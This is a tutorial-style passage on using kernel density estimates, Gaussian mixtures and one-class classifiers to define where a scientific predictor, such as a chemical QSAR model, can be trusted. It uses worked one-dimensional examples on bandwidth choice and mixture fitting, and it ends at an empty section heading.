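# Density estimates and one-class classifiers for deciding where a scientific model can be trusted

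## Drawing a trusted region from the training inputs

Density estimates and one-class classifiers are statistical methods for deciding whether a new input is similar enough to a model's training data to rely on the prediction. Scientists use them alongside a predictor, a model that takes a description of an object, such as a molecule or an alloy, and returns a property, such as toxicity or strength. A predictor returns a value for any input in the right format, and the value doesn't show whether the training data contained anything similar. The methods therefore define a trusted region, the set of inputs for which the user accepts the model's predictions. They draw this region from the training inputs alone.

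Chemists call this region the applicability domain. Their models, known as QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships), predict what a compound does from its structure. Sahigara's doctoral thesis from Milan, *Tools for Prediction of Environmental Properties of Chemicals by QSAR/QSPR within REACH*, gives an example: a QSAR trained only on aromatic compounds, which contain benzene-like rings, may be useless for aliphatic ones, which do not. REACH, the European law on chemicals that came into force in 2007, encourages companies to use QSARs in place of some animal tests, so a prediction from outside the domain could replace an experiment. For validation, REACH refers to five principles that the OECD adopted in 2004, the third of which is "a defined domain of applicability". The principle doesn't specify how to define the domain, and chemists have proposed many methods.

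### Points, scores and cut-offs

Features, which chemists call descriptors, are the numbers that represent an object in the model's input, such as a molecule's weight or its number of rings. An object with *d* features is a point in a *d*-dimensional feature space, and the training set is a cloud of such points. A query is a new input for which someone wants a prediction. It is also a point in this space, and the user has to decide whether it lies close enough to the cloud to trust the model's prediction.

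Drawing a trusted region from the training inputs only makes sense if two objects near each other in feature space should also resemble each other in real life, which Tax (2001), in *One-class classification*, calls the continuity assumption. If the features leave out whatever drives the property, a query can lie in a dense part of the training data and still behave unlike anything in the training set, and no method that uses only the features can detect this.

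In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), who work on properties of materials, use separate models for the predictor and the domain check. The domain check scores how much a query differs from the training data, from 0 where the training data are densest to 1 where there are none nearby. Queries that score below a cut-off are in-domain, and the rest are out-of-domain and rejected. Users can set the cut-off from the training inputs or from prediction errors on data held back from training.

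The score depends only on the training features, so the same score serves any predictor, whether a neural network or a straight-line fit. This is convenient, but it is also a limitation, because two predictors with the same training data can make errors on different inputs and the score cannot reflect that.

Features need a common scale before any of this works. In *FLiP-Z by Zimeck*, Cervantes, Jaramillo-Fierro and Mora (2026) built models of whether an organic molecule resembles a fungicide, and kept only molecules weighing between 90 and 700 daltons. Their other descriptors included the number of rings, which is a single digit for most such molecules. In raw units, a modest difference of 50 daltons counts ten times as much as a drastic difference of five rings. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation,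 which gives it mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Queries go through the same conversion, with the training set's mean and standard deviation. Schultz and colleagues standardised because their density software applies a single width in every direction. However, standardising gives every feature equal weight in measuring similarity, including any that are unrelated to the property.

### Where simple shapes go wrong

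The simplest trusted region is a box. A query falls inside it if each feature lies between that feature's lowest and highest training values. The convex hull is a tighter region, the smallest one without dents or holes that contains every training point. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.

Schultz and colleagues give a counterexample in which the training points lie on a circle. The convex hull is then the whole disc, including its empty middle. If the circle has radius 1, a query at the centre is a distance of 1 from every training point, yet a convex hull test still accepts it. Measuring distance from the mean of the training data also fails. When the points are spread evenly around the circle, their mean is the centre, so the point on the disc farthest from any training data gets the best possible score.

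A one-dimensional example shows the same thing. Suppose a single feature has six training points, at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and three queries, at 1, 5 and 14. Query 1 coincides with a training point. Query 14 is beyond the largest training point. Query 5 falls in the gap between two groups, three units from the nearest training point, while neighbours within a group are one unit apart.

| Query | Range check (0 to 10) | Distance to the mean (5) | Distance to the nearest training point |
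|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | accept | 0 | 3 |
| 14 | reject | 9 | 4 |

The range check, which in one dimension is the same as the convex hull, accepts query 5. Distance to the mean is worse, because it gives query 5 a perfect score of 0 and so ranks it as more typical than all six training points. Any cut-off that accepts query 1 also accepts query 5. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 4.1, does not fix the method. Query 14 is then only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the common rule of rejecting inputs more than three standard deviations away would accept it too.

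Both shapes assume that the trusted region is one solid piece. Schultz and colleagues criticize some more elaborate published methods for a similar reason: they find a single connected region and so exclude separate regions where the predictor may work well. They also note that hulls and ordinary distances barely reflect how sparse the data are, so a query next to one stray training point can look about as safe as a query next to fifty.

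The range check accepts a query at 5 even though no nearby training points support a prediction there. The prediction may still be right. If the property follows a straight line from 2 to 8, a linear fit will be accurate in the gap.

### Density level sets

A better way to define the trusted region is to treat the training inputs as draws from a distribution with density *p*(*x*), which is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare. For a chosen value *t*, the density level set is the set of all points where *p*(*x*) > *t*. It can have holes or several separate pieces, and it grows as *t* falls.

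Level sets are the natural target because, among all regions that hold a given share of the probability, the level set has the smallest volume (length in one dimension, area in two). If a level set *L* and another region *R* hold the same probability, then the parts left after removing their overlap also hold equal probability. The density is above *t* throughout the remaining part of *L* and at most *t* throughout the remaining part of *R*, so *R* must have at least as much volume as *L*.

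Suppose the six points came from a uniform distribution over the stretches from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10. The density is 1/4 on both stretches and zero elsewhere. For any *t* from zero up to just under 1/4, the level set is those two stretches, with a total length of 4. The range check's interval also contains all the probability, but its length is 10 because it includes the gap from 2 to 8, where query 5 lies.

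The trusted region should be small because a region that accepts everything never refuses a legitimate query but also lets in every strange input. Volume measures how much a region lets in strange inputs if they are equally likely to turn up anywhere. This assumption depends on the choice of features. Changing a feature's units is harmless because it multiplies all volumes by the same factor. Replacing the feature by its logarithm stretches some parts of the space more than others, and the level sets of the new density generally pick out different objects.

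In practice *p* is unknown, so the region has to be drawn from the training points, and methods differ in how they do this. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each training point and adds the bumps up, while a Gaussian mixture describes the points as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters. One-class support vector machines fit a boundary directly, without estimating the density. Isolation forests score a point by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest.

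### Learning from one class

Training an ordinary classifier to separate good queries from bad ones requires examples of both, and the bad examples are usually missing. A chemist cannot list in advance the kinds of molecule that future users will submit. Knowing one kind of outlier also does not help much with the next, since a boundary between steels and polymers may put a ceramic on either side. *A review of novelty detection* gives a similar reason for using one-class methods in critical systems, where records of normal operation are plentiful but records of abnormal operation are too few to model.

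Tax defines the one-class problem as the case where examples of only one class, the target class, are available. The task is to draw a boundary that accepts as many target objects as possible while keeping the chance of accepting an outlier low. Tax illustrates the difference from conventional classification with a classifier that separates apples from pears by two measurements. If an unusual apple falls in a far corner of the plot, on the pears' side of the line, the classifier labels it a pear because its only labels are apple and pear. A boundary around the training data flags the same apple as an outlier.

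A classifier's own confidence cannot replace a trusted region drawn from the training inputs, because it can be high far from those inputs. In *Neural Networks*, Bishop (1995) describes the reject option, in which the user refuses to classify an input if the network's largest class probability falls below a threshold. This catches ambiguous inputs, but it can miss inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the training points 0, 1 and 2 belong to class A, and 8, 9 and 10 to class B. If each class follows a bell curve of the same width, Bishop's formula makes the probability of B an S-shaped curve that rises from left to right. At query 5 the probability is one half, so the user refuses to classify. At query 14 it is closer to 1 than at any training point, so the user accepts the classification even though 14 lies outside the range of the training data.

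*Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, by Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, distinguishes confidence estimation, which uses information from the trained classifier, from novelty detection, which flags unusual objects independently of the classifier. Density estimates and one-class classifiers are novelty detection methods.

### Measuring how well a region works

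Coverage is the fraction of queries that fall inside the trusted region. Cervantes and colleagues report coverage above 99.6% for both of their final fungicide models and describe it as excellent. But a region with no boundary would have 100% coverage, so the figure means little without some check on which queries belong inside.

There is no uniquely correct rule for that check, and Schultz and colleagues try four. Under the chemical rule, a query is in-domain if it is the same sort of material as the training data. Under the single-error rule, it is in-domain if the prediction's error is smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. The third rule applies a similar error test to groups of queries. Under the fourth, a group is in-domain if the model's error bars for it are more accurate than a naive baseline. The rules can easily disagree about a query, since a material similar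 to the training data can still have a large prediction error.

Once the labels exist, precision is the share of accepted queries that are in-domain, and recall is the share of in-domain queries that the region accepts. Suppose 80 of 100 queries are in-domain, and a region accepts 60, of which 57 are in-domain. Coverage is 60%, precision is 57/60 or 0.95, and recall is 57/80 or about 0.71. Loosening the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision.

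A domain check can have a respectable F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, while accepting almost every query. For a random forest trained on superconductor data and judged by the single-error rule, Schultz and colleagues report a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.62 and an F1 score of 0.77. The precision matches the share of test queries that were in-domain, 62%, so the chosen cut-off was accepting practically everything and the user would have done as well with no check.

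AUROC, which doesn't require a cut-off, is the probability that the score ranks a random out-of-domain query as stranger than a random in-domain one. With two out-of-domain and three in-domain queries, there are six pairs to compare, and a score that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Cervantes and colleagues demonstrated the guessing level on a separate task, telling fungicides from other molecules. When they shuffled the labels and retrained 100 times, the average AUROC for both models was 0.50. Even when the AUROC is high, the cut-off can be badly placed. AUROC also depends on how strange the out-of-domain examples are, since almost any score can distinguish a polymer from a steel.

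### Where the idea came from

The link between the density of the inputs and the reliability of a network goes back at least to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Companies were slow to adopt neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors. The paper gives a quantitative way to assess novelty and demonstrates it on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry a mixture such as oil, water and gas. In a 1995 paper, Bishop lists the distribution of the inputs as one source of uncertainty in a prediction, alongside uncertainty in the network's parameters and noise in the target data.

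In chemistry, the standard early reference is a review by Jaworska, Nikolova-Jeliazkova and Aldenberg (2005), *QSAR Applicability Domain Estimation by Projection of the Training Set in Descriptor Space*. It treats the training compounds as points in descriptor space and compares four ways of drawing a region around them: ranges, distances, geometric shapes such as the convex hull, and probability densities. Sahigara's thesis, about eight years later, groups the methods in nearly the same way and describes them all as attempts to characterise the interpolation space, the part of descriptor space where a model can make reliable predictions.

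## Kernel density estimates and the choice of bandwidth

A kernel density estimate sums a bump centered on each training point, so it is high where many points lie close together. The user chooses the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, and a poor choice can make an empty gap look more typical than the training data.

### The formula

In one dimension, the estimate at a point *x* is

*p̂*(*x*) = (1/(*nh*)) Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*)

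The sum runs over the *n* training points *x*ᵢ. *K* is the kernel, which sets the shape of each bump, and *h* is the bandwidth. The area under *K* is 1, so dividing by *h* keeps the area of each bump at 1 whatever its width, and dividing by *n* gives the whole estimate an area of 1, as a density must have. The most common kernel is the Gaussian, *K*(*u*) = e^(−*u*²/2)/√(2π), a bell curve with a peak height of 0.399.

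To check a query, the user standardises its features. Software then measures the distance from the query to each training point in bandwidths, calculates the height of each point's bump at that distance and averages the heights. The user accepts the query if the average is above the cut-off.

With *d* features the formula hardly changes:

*p̂*(*x*) = (1/(*nh*^*d*)) Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*)

*K* is now a round bump in *d* dimensions with volume 1 under it. A more general version replaces the single number *h* with a matrix, which lets the bumps tilt and be longer in some directions than others. The matrix has *d*(*d*+1)/2 independent entries, which is 3 for two features but 325 for 25 features, too many to tune by hand.

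Round bumps fit correlated features poorly. If two features rise and fall together, the training points form a thin diagonal streak, and a round bump wide enough to join neighbours along the streak also extends beyond it on both sides. Standardising each feature separately doesn't help, because the features remain correlated. In *When lookout sees crackle*, Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026) rotate the data as well as scaling them, so that the features become uncorrelated with a variance of about 1. They estimate the correlations with a method that resists outliers. An earlier version of their algorithm scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1, which lets one extreme value squeeze all the other points together.

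### Gaussian and Epanechnikov kernels

The Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so every training point adds something to the density at every query point. The main alternative is the Epanechnikov kernel, *K*(*u*) = ¾(1 − *u*²) for *u* between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. Its graph is an upside-down parabola that reaches zero one bandwidth from the training point.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the Epanechnikov kernel as the most efficient, meaning that it needs the fewest data points for a given accuracy, and attributes the Gaussian's popularity to its smoother curves. The difference in efficiency is only about 5%. For a trusted region, the kernel's behavior far from the data matters more. Schultz and colleagues chose the Epanechnikov kernel partly because it gives distant queries a density of exactly zero, but this also means it cannot rank them. In the six-point example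 (training points at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10), an Epanechnikov kernel with bandwidth 1 gives zero density to both queries 5 and 14, while a Gaussian kernel with the same bandwidth gives query 5 about 70 times the density of query 14.

The hard edge also makes the choice of bandwidth matter more. If the user accepts every query with a density above zero, the trusted region is everything within one bandwidth of a training point.

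The same bandwidth gives less smoothing with an Epanechnikov kernel than with a Gaussian one. An Epanechnikov kernel with bandwidth *h* has a standard deviation of *h*/√5, so its bandwidth must be about 2.24 times that of a Gaussian kernel to match its spread.

The kernel also affects how much computation a query takes. The direct calculation needs *n* distances, each over *d* features, so 2,000 training points with 25 features take about 50,000 multiplications, which is trivial on a laptop. For larger sets, software can sort the training points into a tree and skip branches that are too far away to matter. With an Epanechnikov kernel, those branches contribute exactly zero, so skipping them loses no accuracy. Schultz and colleagues state that the tree searches in scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, scale with log *n* or *n* log *n*. Their measured run times, which cover their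 whole procedure including fitting the predictors, grew roughly with the square of the number of training points and in proportion to the number of features. Either search method has to keep the entire training set, which could be awkward for a company that wants to share a model but not its compounds.

### Two bandwidths on six points

With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the training point at 1 adds 0.399 to the sum at query 1, and its neighbours at 0 and 2 add 0.242 each. The other group is at least seven bandwidths away and adds almost nothing. The total is 0.883, and dividing by *nh* = 6 gives a density of 0.147. At query 5, the nearest training points are three bandwidths away and add only 0.0044 each, so the density is 0.0015, nearly 100 times lower.

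With a wider bandwidth of 4, each group adds 0.301 + 0.242 + 0.183 at query 5, for a total of 1.452 from both sides. Dividing by 24 gives a density of 0.060. At query 1, which is a training point, the near group adds 1.172 but the far group adds only 0.172, and the density is 0.056. The density at query 5, in the empty gap, is in fact higher than at any of the six training points, where it reaches at most 0.059. Any cut-off that accepts even one training point therefore also accepts query 5. The density at query 14 is still only 0.023, so a cut-off can still reject queries beyond the edge of the data even when a wide bandwidth has filled in the middle.

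The order of queries 1 and 5 switches at a bandwidth of about 3.5. Changing the kernel does not prevent the switch. An Epanechnikov kernel with the same spread as the Gaussian of bandwidth 4 gives 0.050 at query 1 and 0.066 at query 5. According to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, the bandwidth affects the estimate much more than the shape of the kernel does.

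Standardising the data does not prevent this either. The standard deviation of the six points is about 4.1, mostly because of the gap. A bandwidth of 1 looks harmless in standardised units, but it equals about 4.1 in the original units, which is above the bandwidth at which the switch occurs.

### Bias and variance

More data would not fix this. Suppose, as before, that the points come from a uniform distribution over the stretches from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10. The true density is then 0.25 at query 1 and zero at query 5. Averaged over all possible samples, a kernel density estimate equals the true density blurred by the kernel. With bandwidth 4, the blurred values are 0.056 at query 1 and 0.060 at query 5, almost the same as the estimates from the six points. Adding training points at this bandwidth would bring the estimates closer to these wrong values.

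Statisticians call this systematic error *bias*. Where the density is smooth, the bias is roughly proportional to *h*² times the curvature of the density, so the estimate is too low at peaks and too high in valleys. Halving the bandwidth cuts the bias to about a quarter.

A very narrow bandwidth instead makes the estimate depend heavily on the particular training sample. With bandwidth 0.1, the density is 0.66 at the training point at 1 but only 0.000005 at 1.5, halfway to the next one. The trusted region is six narrow intervals, and another six points from the same distribution would put the intervals elsewhere. This dependence on the sample, called variance, is roughly proportional to 1/(*nh*^*d*), because only training points within about one bandwidth of the query contribute much, and a narrow bandwidth leaves few of them.

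The usual measure of total error is the integrated squared error, which is the squared gap between the estimate and the true density, added up over the whole space. *Bandwidth selection*, a set of university course notes, points out that this error depends on the sample, so theorists usually work with its average over samples. That average is roughly a squared bias that grows as *h*⁴ plus a variance that shrinks as 1/(*nh*^*d*). The bandwidth that minimizes this sum is proportional to *n*^(−1/(*d*+4)). Going from 100 to 10,000 training points should shrink the bandwidth by 60% with one feature but by only 15% with 25, which indicates how quickly the need for data grows with the number of features.

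### Ways to set the bandwidth

**Rules of thumb.** Scott's rule sets the bandwidth to the spread of the data times *n*^(−1/(*d*+4)). Silverman's rule uses (*n*(*d*+2)/4)^(−1/(*d*+4)) instead, which gives a bandwidth about 1.06 times as wide in one dimension. Silverman's rule minimises the average integrated squared error if the true density is a single bell curve, and Scott's is a simplification of it. Both can be computed instantly. But if the data form several clusters, the gaps between them inflate the spread and make the bandwidth too wide. SciPy's *Kernel density estimation* warns that its estimator, which uses Scott's rule by default, works best on data with one peak.

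Some versions of the rule replace the standard deviation with the interquartile range divided by 1.34, whenever that is smaller, to protect against outliers. This would not help with the six points, because their spread comes from two equal groups, which make the interquartile range wide too.

**Cross-validated likelihood** removes each training point in turn, estimates the density at that point from the others, and picks the bandwidth that maximizes the product of these densities. If the point were left in, its own bump would add to the density there, and the narrowest bandwidth would always be chosen. The method favors estimates that put probability where new data from the same source will fall, and it doesn't assume the density has any particular shape.

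For the six points, it gives a bandwidth of about 1.25. The table compares this with the bandwidths from the two rules of thumb, using a Gaussian kernel for all three. The last column gives the lowest density among the six training points, so a cut-off just below that value accepts all six points.

| Method | Bandwidth | Density at query 1 | Density at query 5 | Lowest training density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
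| Cross-validated likelihood | 1.25 | 0.130 | 0.007 | 0.107 |
| Scott's rule | 3.13 | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.060 |
| Silverman's rule | 3.31 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Fixed by hand | 4.00 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.052 |

With that cut-off, cross-validation rejects query 5 by a wide margin, Scott's rule rejects it narrowly, and Silverman's rule accepts it. The bandwidths from the two rules of thumb differ by only 6%, and few users would consider which rule their software applies.

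Cross-validated likelihood is sensitive to outliers and duplicates. A single stray training point can force the bandwidth up. If there were a seventh point at 30, an Epanechnikov kernel would need a bandwidth above 20. Otherwise, the density at 30 would be zero when that point was left out, making the whole product zero. Duplicates favour small bandwidths, and if every training point has an exact copy, the likelihood rises without limit as the bandwidth shrinks to zero. Chemical data sets can contain repeated measurements of one compound, so it is worth removing duplicates first.

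A second version, least-squares cross-validation, also leaves points out but aims to minimise the integrated squared error.

**Distances between neighbours.** Schultz and colleagues used a scikit-learn function that sets the bandwidth from nearest-neighbour distances. They acknowledged that careful tuning might give better results, but they wanted a simple method with no risk of test data leaking into the assessment. By default, the function takes the distance from each training point to its kth nearest neighbour, where k is 30% of the number of points, and averages these distances. If the data form four equal clusters, each holds only 25% of the points, so the kth neighbour is in a different cluster and the bandwidth spans the gap between clusters.

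The effect can be abrupt. For the six points, the average distance to the second-nearest other training point is 1.7. The third-nearest is always in the other group, so the average distance rises to 7. An Epanechnikov kernel with a bandwidth of 7 again gives query 5 a higher density than query 1.

Hyndman and colleagues also use gaps between points in an algorithm for finding anomalies. The algorithm grows a ball around every training point and records the distance each time balls meet and join separate groups of points. For the six points, these distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The original version based the bandwidth on the distance just before the largest jump, here 1, which would have worked well. But anomalies can themselves create the largest jump, and the researchers thought this choice was unlikely to give a reliable density for heavy-tailed distributions. The revised version uses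 a high percentile of the distances instead. The researchers show that for a wide range of distributions this bandwidth shrinks as data accumulate, but slowly enough that the number of points under each bump keeps growing. The estimate then converges to the true density.

### When one bandwidth doesn't fit all the data

Suppose a training set has a tight group at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and a loose one at 8, 10 and 12. A chemist might have data like this if one project made many near-identical compounds and another explored widely. With a Gaussian bandwidth of 0.1, a query at 9 gets a density of practically zero because it is ten bandwidths from its nearest neighbours, even though it lies inside the loose group. With a bandwidth of 2, a query at 2 gets a density of 0.064, higher than the 0.058 at the training points at 8 and 12, even though its distance from the edge of the tight group is 18 times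 that group's spacing. No bandwidth between these two suits both groups.

The same difficulty arises across features, because standardising gives them all equal weight. If the property changes sharply with one feature and hardly at all with another, the bumps are too wide in the first direction or too narrow in the second. A bandwidth matrix could allow for this, but the methods described above set the bandwidth from the inputs alone, which do not show how strongly the property depends on each feature.

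Adaptive bandwidths address the problem of clusters with different spreads, but not the problem with the features. Some methods give each training point its own width, based on the distance to its neighbours or on a rough first estimate of the density. With a width of 0.1 for the tight group and 2 for the loose one, the density falls to 0.0004 at query 2 and is 0.069 at query 9, so a sensible cut-off rejects query 2 and accepts query 9. Other methods set the width at the query, widening the kernel until it covers *k* training points. With a flat kernel, this ranks queries exactly as the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour would, so density and distance methods are less distinct than their names suggest.

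An adaptive bandwidth, which widens bumps where data are sparse, can enlarge the accepted patch around a lone training point or remove the patch entirely, depending on the cut-off. A wider bump reaches further but is lower, because its total volume stays at 1. In *d* dimensions, doubling the width divides the height by 2^*d*.

### A good density estimate can give a bad region

Most bandwidth selectors are designed to make the density estimate accurate everywhere. To define a trusted region, we only need to know whether the density is above or below the cut-off. A rough estimate is enough for most queries, and accuracy matters near the edge of the region, where the density is close to the cut-off.

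*Asymptotics and optimal bandwidth selection for highest density region estimation* (Samworth and Wand, 2010) illustrates the difference with a mixture of two bell curves. Two thirds of the probability comes from a broad bell with standard deviation 1, and one third from a spike at its centre with standard deviation 0.1. The level set that holds 80% of the probability runs from about −1.04 to 1.04. The true density is about 1.6 at the top of the spike and 0.16 at the edges of the region. Squared errors near the spike dominate the total, so the best bandwidth for estimating the density is narrow. But the spike is deep inside the region, so its exact height doesn't matter for locating the edges. There, a narrow bandwidth only makes the estimate noisier, and a considerably wider one locates the edges better.

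Samworth and Wand measure the error of an estimated region by the probability that a new input falls inside the true region or the estimated one, but not both. They show that, for large samples, this error depends on the density's shape only through its level, slope and curvature at the region's edges. In the symmetric case with one connected region, they prove that the best bandwidth shrinks as *n*^(−1/5), the same rate as for estimating the density, but with a different constant in front.

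They turned this into a bandwidth selector and compared it with least-squares cross-validation on 250 simulated samples from the spike density. With 1,000 points per sample, their selector was better for the regions holding 80% and 50% of the probability, while cross-validation was better for the region holding 20%, which lies around the spike. With 100,000 points, their selector was better for all three regions. On ten test densities with 1,000 points, cross-validation did better on the five more intricate ones. The new selector must estimate slopes and curvatures, which is hard with little data, and many scientific training sets have fewer than 1,000 points.

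Doss and Weng (2018), in *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimators of multivariate level sets*, extended the work to more than one feature. They drew 250 samples of 2,000 points from each of 13 two-dimensional densities. For regions holding 80% of the probability, the tailored bandwidth outperformed cross-validation on 12 of the 13 densities. For the 50% and 20% regions, it did so on 8. The 80% result is the relevant one here because a trusted region is usually meant to hold most of the probability. In a two-dimensional version of the spike density, the cross-validated bandwidth split what should have been one region into many, so a user would wrongly reject queries that fell in the gaps.

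Doss and Weng also tried the tailored bandwidth on two real data sets, after compressing each to two features. A region fitted to 345 benign breast tumours, and meant to hold 90% of such cases, excluded 99% of malignant tumours and 9% of new benign ones. A region fitted to 400 genuine banknotes excluded only 61% of forgeries, along with 4% of genuine notes. They suggest that using all four original features might have helped with the banknotes. Their theory covers any number of features, but their software handles only two, so it is not yet much use for chemical data with 25 features.

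*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) chooses the bandwidth of its kernel estimator based on how many queries the method flags as novel. The method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged queries, so within that limit more flags should mean better detection. The limit no longer holds if one tries several bandwidths and keeps the one with the most flags, because the extra flags may be due to chance. The procedure therefore needs an additional constraint on how the data influence the choice.

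### How much detection changes with bandwidth

Few of these results show how quickly performance deteriorates when the bandwidth is wrong. *OT-DETECT* (2026) gives some direct evidence. Its detector looks for attacks on computer-controlled physical systems by comparing two kernel density estimates. At each cut-off, a larger bandwidth reduced false alarms but made the detector slower to raise the alarm. When the bandwidth was large enough, the two densities became too similar to distinguish. *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* (Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues, 2017) describes the same trade-off for a one-class classifier, which flags too many points as anomalies when the kernel width is small and misses many anomalies when it is large.

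*The Kernel Spatial Scan Statistic* (2019) suggests there may be some room for error in choosing the bandwidth. Its method searches a map for a patch where events are unusually common. This is a different task from estimating a density, but it also uses a kernel with a bandwidth. In tests on data from Philadelphia, the researchers planted a patch of known width and searched for it with 30 bandwidths, from a hundredth of that width to ten times it. The search worked well with bandwidths from half the true width to twice it.

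For the six points, too, a factor of two is about the limit for increasing the bandwidth. At the cross-validated bandwidth of 1.25, the lowest estimated density at any training point is 16 times the density at query 5. Doubling the bandwidth cuts that ratio to 1.5, and tripling it makes the density at query 5 the higher of the two. Users can check their own data by halving and doubling the bandwidth, resetting the cut-off each time to accept the same share of training points, and seeing which queries cross the cut-off.

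## Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the training inputs as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters, or components. A Gaussian kernel density estimate is an extreme case, with an equally weighted round component centered on each training point. A mixture normally has far fewer components, and the user fits their positions, sizes and shapes to the data. Scoring a query requires only the fitted numbers, so a company can share the trusted region without sharing its compounds.

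### The mixture density

The density at a point *x* is

*p*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₘ *N*(*x* | *μ*ₘ, *C*ₘ)

The sum runs over the components. The weights *w*ₘ are positive and add up to 1. Each component is a Gaussian in *d* dimensions:

*N*(*x* | *μ*, *C*) = (2π)^(−*d*/2) |*C*|^(−1/2) e^(−½(*x*−*μ*)ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*x*−*μ*))

The mean *μ* is the component's centre. The covariance matrix *C* sets its width in each direction and its tilt, so one component can fit a long, diagonal cluster of correlated features that would otherwise need many round components. The determinant |*C*| grows with the component's volume, and dividing by its square root gives wider components lower peaks. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*(*x*), which is higher where the estimated density is lower. With a single component, it ranks queries in the same order as their Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

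For the six points 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, the best-fitting single Gaussian has mean 5 and standard deviation 4.1. The best sensible two-component mixture has means 1 and 9, equal weights, and a standard deviation of 0.82 for each component.

| | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|
| Density at query 1 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| Density at query 5 | 0.098 | 0.000003 |
| Density at query 14 | 0.009 | 0.000000002 |
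| Lowest training density | 0.046 | 0.12 |

A single Gaussian fails in the same way as distance to the mean, because its density peaks in the empty gap. In a two-component mixture, query 5 is 4.9 standard deviations from either mean, and the density there is about 38,000 times lower than at any training point.

### Expectation-maximisation

Fitting a mixture is circular. Calculating a component's mean requires knowing which points belong to it, and deciding which points belong to it requires knowing its mean. The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

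1. For each training point, calculate *w*ₘ*N*(*x* | *μ*ₘ, *C*ₘ) for every component and divide by the total. The results are the components' responsibilities for that point, and they add up to 1.
2. Set each weight to the component's average responsibility. Recalculate each mean and covariance from all the points, counting each point in proportion to the component's responsibility for it.
3. Repeat until the likelihood, the product of the densities at the training points, stops rising.

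No round of fitting can lower the likelihood. If the six-point fit starts badly, with means of 2 and 8 and standard deviations of 4.1, the left component takes 75% of the responsibility for the point at 2 and 25% for the point at 8. This moves its mean the wrong way, to 2.49. Its standard deviation still shrinks, to 3.2, so the next round separates the groups more sharply. Over the next three rounds the mean moves to 1.99, 1.34 and 1.00, and by the fifth round the standard deviation has settled at 0.82.

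The algorithm finds a local best fit, which depends on the starting values. If both components start with the same mean and width, they share every point equally and stay identical, so the result is a single Gaussian. Software therefore often starts from *k*-means, a quick method that assigns each point to the nearest of *k* cluster centres.

### How many components

More components can always raise the likelihood, so users need some other way to choose their number. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for each adjustable number:

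BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *n* is the number of training points, and *L* is the likelihood. A lower BIC is better. For the six points, a one-component mixture has two parameters and a BIC of 37.5. A two-component mixture has five parameters (two means, two variances and one free weight) and a BIC of 31.9, so it is the better choice by this criterion.

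Cross-validated likelihood can choose the number of components as well as a bandwidth. For the six points, the total log-likelihood is −18.5 for one component and −26.2 for two, so the method selects the model that gives the empty gap the highest density. When the point at 0 is left out, the left component is fitted only to the points at 1 and 2. Its standard deviation drops to 0.5, which puts 0 three standard deviations from its mean. If the two components must share one width, their total is −18.4, almost the same as for one component. Three points per cluster are too few to estimate a separate width for each, even with a single feature.

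The shortage of data gets much worse with more features. With 25 features, each component has 351 parameters, 325 of them for its covariance matrix. A training set of a few hundred compounds is too small to fit even two such components well. Restricting each matrix to its diagonal cuts the 325 entries to 25, but the components can then no longer represent correlations between features. Sharing one full matrix among all components keeps the correlations but forces every cluster into the same shape.

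### Components that collapse

If the user asks for three components on the six points, *k*-means has to split one of the groups, leaving one point alone. The component fitted to that point has no spread. As its width shrinks towards zero, its density at the point rises without limit, and the likelihood rises with it. In *d* dimensions, the same thing happens to any component with *d* or fewer points, because its ellipsoid is flat in at least one direction. Statisticians call such a component singular.

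The standard fix is to regularise the fit by adding a small constant to every variance. Scikit-learn adds 0.000001 by default, which prevents a crash but not a bad fit. With that constant, the BIC on the six points is 24.7 for three components, which is better than for two, and −20 for six components, one on each point. The trusted region would then be six tiny regions, and the fitted numbers would be the training set itself, which defeats the purpose of sharing them. Adding 0.01 instead makes two components the best choice again. It's worth checking a fitted mixture for components with tiny variances or very few points before trusting its BIC.

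### Shapes that Gaussians fit badly

If training points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, a single Gaussian fitted to them peaks at the empty centre, where its density is 2.7 times that on the circle. Adding components fixes this. With four Gaussians, each covering a quarter of the circle, the density at the centre is practically zero.

But each of the four components is a straight, narrow ellipse laid along a curved arc, so its ends stick out beyond the circle. At (0.71, 0.71), where two arcs meet, the density is 0.05. At (0.9, 0.9), where two ellipses cross 0.27 outside the circle, it is 0.23. Any cut-off that accepts all the training points therefore also accepts the four empty corners where the ellipses cross. With eight components, the ellipses cross only about 0.05 outside the circle, but the mixture now uses 47 parameters to describe a circle, which needs only three (two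 for its centre and one for its radius).

### Generative topographic maps

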